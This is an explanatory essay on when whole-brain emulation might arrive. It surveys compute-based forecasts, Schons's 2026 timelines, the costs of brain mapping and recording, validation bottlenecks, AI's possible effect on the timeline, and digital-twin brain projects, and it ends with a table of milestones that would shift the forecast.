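In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) extrapolated the brain's computing power from the retina's. He assumed that the retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions a second (10 × 1,000,000 × 100). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s.

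A gaming graphics card released in 2022 for about $1,600 does roughly 8 × 10^13 arithmetic operations a second, close to Moravec's estimate of 10^14 for matching the brain. But Moravec was estimating the computing needed to do the brain's work by any efficient method, and robot vision programs find edges without simulating cells. Simulating the cells would take much more computing. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain of spiking neurons would need 10^18 operations a second, 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

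Kurzweil has long predicted that machines will reach human level in 2029. According to the Foresight Institute, he based his estimates on the idea that this would require simulating neurons and copying the circuits of real brains. Language models have since acquired many human abilities without copying any brain's wiring. Kurzweil's date could therefore prove right without brain emulation, in which case it would not be evidence about when emulation will arrive.

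In a 2009 TED talk, Markram said that scientists could build a human brain within ten years. Ten years later, Yong (2019) reported in *The Atlantic* that Markram said he had never intended the simulation to do much, and that he described it as a test bed for scientists' hypotheses. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Yong that a test bed would be very valuable, but that scientists would already need very advanced ideas about the brain to build one.

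Sebastian Seung, who studies connectomes, complained in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* that Markram's project had no well-defined criterion for success. Without one, it's hard to say exactly how far the project fell short. But it didn't build a human brain, and when it ended in 2024, its most detailed models covered parts of a rat brain.

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated from the growth of supercomputers to estimate when the hardware for emulating a human brain would be available. They expected a supercomputer fast enough to simulate its spiking neurons in about 2019, to include ion channels in about 2033, and to add the chemistry in about 2044. They estimated that spiking neurons would need 10^18 operations a second, which Frontier became the first supercomputer to reach on the standard benchmark in 2022, so their first date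 was only three years early. They also thought that if ion channels were detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century and emulation of small mammals one or two decades sooner, but it's too early to judge those dates.

In *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?* (2019), Klaus Stiefel and Daniel Brooks wrote that, despite faster computers, no simulation of a whole mammalian brain had come close to explaining even animal behaviour. Two of the reasons they gave were that modellers usually had no clear hypothesis to test and that they had too few measurements to constrain their parameters. They used small systems such as the crustacean stomach circuit to show how serious the lack of measurements is. Faster computers don't help with either problem. Five years later, Lu and colleagues ran a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but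 still had to fill in most of its wiring from general patterns.

### What forecasters expect now

Max Schons, who led the project behind Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, gives one of the most detailed recent forecasts in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). He expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or larval zebrafish, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks the first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

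Schons calls these numbers optimistic. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. His forecast for a human emulation therefore runs from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because builders will have to combine data from many individuals, so the emulations would not preserve anyone's memories or personality.

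In 2023, Schons thought brain emulation was absurd. He says a year of research changed his mind. The three breakthroughs he describes all make it cheaper to map a brain's wiring, but none makes it easier to test whether the resulting model is right.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave similar timelines of three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish, and probably a few decades for a human. This isn't independent support for Schons's forecast, because the institute was reporting on the same survey and quoted Schons, and one of the survey's authors works there.

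People on the forecasting website Metaculus expect a longer wait. In October 2025, the 173 forecasters who had answered its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) had a combined estimate of November 2073. The site gave a range from January 2042 to 2207, which is too wide to suggest that they know much. They will also wait decades to find out if they were right, so they have had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Still, 2073 is well inside the range that Schons allows for delays.

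All of these dates depend on funding. Schons thinks even the small-animal stage needs about $100 million, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. If nobody funds the fly or fish emulations, the mouse and human emulations will be delayed too.

### What it would cost to map a mouse or a human brain

The simplest estimate of the cost of mapping a brain multiplies its number of neurons by the cost per neuron. That cost was about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and has been about $100 in recent projects on small animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the survey's findings, projects about $1 per neuron by 2030.

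| Cost per neuron | Where the figure comes from | Mouse, 70 million neurons | Human, 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Schons's current figure for proofreading alone in rodents | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Recent connectomes of small animals | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | Schons's target for a mouse | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1 | Projection for 2030 | $70 million | $86 billion |
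| $0.01 | Schons's target for a human | $700,000 | $860 million |

Schons compares his figures with a 2023 estimate for the mouse by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. The Trust estimated that imaging would cost $200 to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading, in which people correct the tracing, would cost another $7 to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron, and make up nearly all of the total. The whole project could take 17 years.

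The three breakthroughs could cut this cost. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue to up to 20 times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show synapses. The nonprofit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which dyes turn into a colour code that software can follow. Google's tracing tool, PATHFINDER, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. Schons thinks these advances could make it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron.

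That estimate may be slightly too low. Schons says PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If this means an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain of 500 mm³ would take about 7.4 million hours, or a year's work for 3,700 people. At $30 an hour, that would cost about $220 million. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Either way, the estimated cost has fallen far below $7 billion.

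The cost per neuron is less useful for extrapolating from mice to humans, because microscopes have to image the brain's whole volume. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but about 3,000 times the volume. Schons multiplies his $100 million figure for a mouse connectome by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome. Multiplying by 3,000 gives $300 billion. Both totals are based on today's equipment prices and are higher than the tens of billions he expects a complete human emulation to cost. His forecast therefore depends on mapping becoming much cheaper by the 2040s.

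### What the mapping cost leaves out

The costs in the table cover only scanning the brain. Building an emulation also requires finding the numbers and rules that turn the scan into a working model. This is a largely separate job, so much of the work would remain even if the connectome were free.

Recordings of activity are the most direct way to find and test those numbers. Schons calculates that recording every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would produce 14 billion readings a second. The best optical methods record about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings, so they would have to improve 700-fold. Recording a human brain at the same rate would produce 17.2 trillion readings a second and require an 860,000-fold improvement.

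*State of Brain Emulation 2025* reports that the capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. If that continued, researchers could record a whole mouse brain in about 41 years and a whole human brain in about 85. Schons's own examples suggest faster growth, about twelvefold per decade from a 1980s starting point of perhaps five cells recorded 200 times a second. At that rate, the wait would be 26 years for the mouse and 55 for the human.

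If the faster trend continues, a complete recording of a mouse brain would arrive in the early 2050s, well after Schons's date for a mouse emulation. It might never arrive, because brain tissue scatters so much light. Schons accepts that whole-brain recording in mammals will remain infeasible in the near term, so his date for the mouse depends on inferring what neurons do from their structure and molecules, an approach he calls speculative and "surprisingly underexplored".

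Researchers might have to work out such rules only once for each species and could then apply them to every new scan, which would make the second job much less work than it looks. But the rules would have to predict differences between individuals, and when Yad and Nabila applied parameters fitted on one fly's compass wiring to another fly's, the model usually failed.

The rules for learning are harder to find than the rules for firing. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and an electrode can record this directly. Synapses change strength over minutes or hours, and new ones form over days, but the microscopes that show synapses in the most detail work only on dead tissue.

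### Why the slowest step sets the date

Let C be the year in which a fast enough computer exists, S the year in which someone can scan the brain, P the year in which researchers have the data to set the parameters, and V the year in which they can show that the model is right. Then

earliest date for a validated emulation = the latest of C, S, P and V

A forecast based only on when computers will be powerful enough can be right if computing is the slowest step. If another step is slower, the forecast is too early. Computers may already be powerful enough for models that use spiking neurons. If scanning is ready in 2035 but validation isn't ready until 2060, the forecast should be 2060, and cheaper scanning won't change it.

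Builders may also have to repeat earlier steps after a failed test. Suppose it takes five years to scan a mouse brain and two years to build and test the model. If the first model fails because the scan missed an important molecule, and the second fails because the new scan missed another, the third will be finished 21 years after the project began. A forecast based on one scan would be seven years.

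Faster computers would not shorten some tests. Checking whether a simulated mouse remembers a maze after a month requires waiting a month to see whether real mice do. Testing whether a human emulation changes over the years as a person does would take years.

Builders could run a model as soon as they had a scan and a computer, as programmers did within days with the male fly's connectome. But without validation, nobody would know whether the result was an emulation. If a forecast doesn't include a test, people can declare success as soon as something runs. Markram's ten-year promise had this problem.

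### How AI could speed things up

The case for earlier dates starts with tracing. Proofreading was by far the largest cost in the Wellcome estimate, and software has already removed most of it. Schons says many experts expect to solve the remaining problems in the near term. Expansion microscopy could also reduce the number of parameters modellers have to guess, because dyes can mark receptors and other molecules in the same tissue that provides the wiring.

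AI could make experiments more efficient too. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) compares Wang and colleagues' model of the mouse visual cortex to a flight simulator, because scientists could practise on it before working with an animal. Automated laboratories could then run the most promising experiments on many animals at once, as Haspel and colleagues propose for the worm. If rules found in small animals also held in mammals, researchers wouldn't need to record every neuron in a mouse.

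Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process much. He points out that the process has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and that the main bottlenecks involve handling biological tissue, which takes as long as the chemistry and physics require.

The effect of AI on the date of an emulation depends mostly on how much it speeds up laboratory work. Suppose a mouse emulation would take 15 years, with six for tracing, analysis and modelling and nine for preparing tissue, imaging and experiments on animals. If AI did the first six years of work 100 times faster, the project would still take just over nine years, making it only about 1.7 times as fast. If automation also cut the laboratory work to three years, the project would take about three years and be nearly five times as fast.

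Money can shorten some of that work, since twice as many microscopes can image a brain in half the time. But studying a month-old memory in a mouse takes at least a month, however much equipment is available. AI needs data to learn from, and The Transmitter pointed out in 2026 that the first large AI models of brain activity are appearing in areas where researchers had spent decades building up shared data and standards.

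Metaculus forecasters are also sceptical that AI would bring quick success. In November 2025, they gave a 1 percent chance that human mind uploading will have happened five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people (will_aldred, 2024). This seems too confident, because nobody knows how much such an AI could improve microscopes or laboratory robots in five years. But a low number is reasonable, because uploading a particular person is much harder than building the generic emulation Schons has in mind.

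AI will probably bring forward complete scans of mammalian brains more than it brings forward validated models of them. If so, there may be a period when researchers have complete maps of these brains but can't build working emulations from them.

### Digital twins of living people

Some researchers want to model living people's brains without waiting for a complete scan. A 2026 review by Ruohan Zhang and colleagues, "Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement", discusses this approach and defines a digital twin brain as a model of one person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human*, the review proposes a "measurement-defined emulation scale". On this scale, a model's achievable fidelity depends on how detailed and complete the measurements are and whether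 researchers can update them, rather than on how many neurons the model has.

This is a better basis for forecasts than neuron count, by which the Fudan model reached human scale in 2024. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports that the review treats current systems of this kind as partial counterparts that don't continuously track a living brain. The article also cites a survey of human digital twins across medicine, in which only 18 of 149 studies had a model that was personalised, kept up to date and able to make predictions.

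Zhang and colleagues suggest building a digital twin of a living person's brain by combining electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and MRI scans of the whole brain. Most of the information about that person would have to come from MRI, and the finer details would be averages from other people's brains. The twin might predict how a disease will spread through the person's brain, but it would be unlikely to contain their memories.

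Regular updates do help with testing. The model can predict the next scan before anyone has taken it, so its builders can't have used that scan to set the parameters. In a 2025 study, researchers updated a model in real time with recordings from electrodes on macaques' brains, and it distinguished between awake and anaesthetised animals. That distinction is easy, but researchers could use the same set-up for harder predictions.

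Stanford University announced the largest new project of this type on 2 November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, or 140 hours each, collected over five years. Private donors are paying for it, and Stanford hasn't disclosed the amount. Nine days after the announcement, Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

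The team will use two kinds of scanner. A powerful functional MRI machine can locate activity to about a millimetre but is slow. A helmet that measures the brain's magnetic fields is accurate to the millisecond but poor at locating the source. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) hypothesises that a model forced to match both kinds of recording and people's behaviour will show brain activity in more detail than either scanner can. The institute thinks this detail could rival that from electrodes inside the brain.

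This may work for some features of brain activity, since each scanner makes up for the other's weaknesses. But very different patterns of firing can produce the same scan, as with the Fudan model, so the scans alone can't show whether the added detail is right. The team could check that detail by comparing the model's predictions with recordings from patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

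The institute plans to test the model on conditions left out of training and on other groups' data, and to compare it with simpler models. These are good tests, and the Fudan team's comparison with task scans didn't include simpler models. The project also aims to predict how the brain responds when disturbed, which would be a stricter test. But the model will be an artificial neural network whose parts don't correspond to a person's neurons. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms it will be a simulation, so even complete success by 2031 would be only weak evidence that human emulation was close.

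### Results that should change the forecast

The table lists results that would be good reasons to expect emulation earlier or later than Schons does. The exact thresholds are debatable, but researchers could measure each result.

| What to measure | Reason to expect emulation sooner | Reason to expect it later |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | By 2030, someone maps and checks 10 mm³ of mouse brain for less than $10 per neuron | The cost is still above $100 per neuron |
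| Recording | By 2030, someone records over 90 percent of a fish's or fly's neurons individually, 100 times a second for an hour | No one has done this in any animal by 2035 |
| Predicting activity | A simulation built from the ZAPBench fish's own wiring beats the best forecasting models on new kinds of stimulus | It does no better than models without the wiring |
| Predicting interventions | For fly neurons chosen at random, a model finds 90 percent of those that change behaviour when switched on or off, with under 10 percent false alarms | Models succeed only on circuits that researchers already understood |
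| Inferring function from structure | A rule predicts half of the repeatable variance in mouse cell types left out of its training | The rule works in worms or flies but fails in mice |
| Molecules needed | Adding more than ten kinds of molecule to the scan no longer improves predictions | Predictions keep improving beyond 100 kinds |
| Learning | A simulated fly learns and forgets a new smell at the same rate as living flies, without being refitted | Modellers have to refit the synapses for every task |
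| Copying individuals | Models of ten flies predict the preferred turning direction of at least nine | They get about five right, as guessing would |

Researchers may well reach the mapping milestone first, since costs are already falling and the US National Institutes of Health is funding a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Reaching that milestone would get a lot of attention, but it should change the forecast the least, because Schons's dates already assume that mapping will become cheap.

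The test of inferring function from structure should change the forecast the most. If a rule learned from small animals worked in mice by the early 2030s, researchers could set most of a mouse model's parameters from a scan, and a human emulation in the late 2040s would be plausible. If the rule failed, they would have to wait for much better recordings. If the trends above continue, a complete recording of a mouse brain would arrive in the 2050s or 2060s, and a human emulation would probably take until the end of the century or longer.
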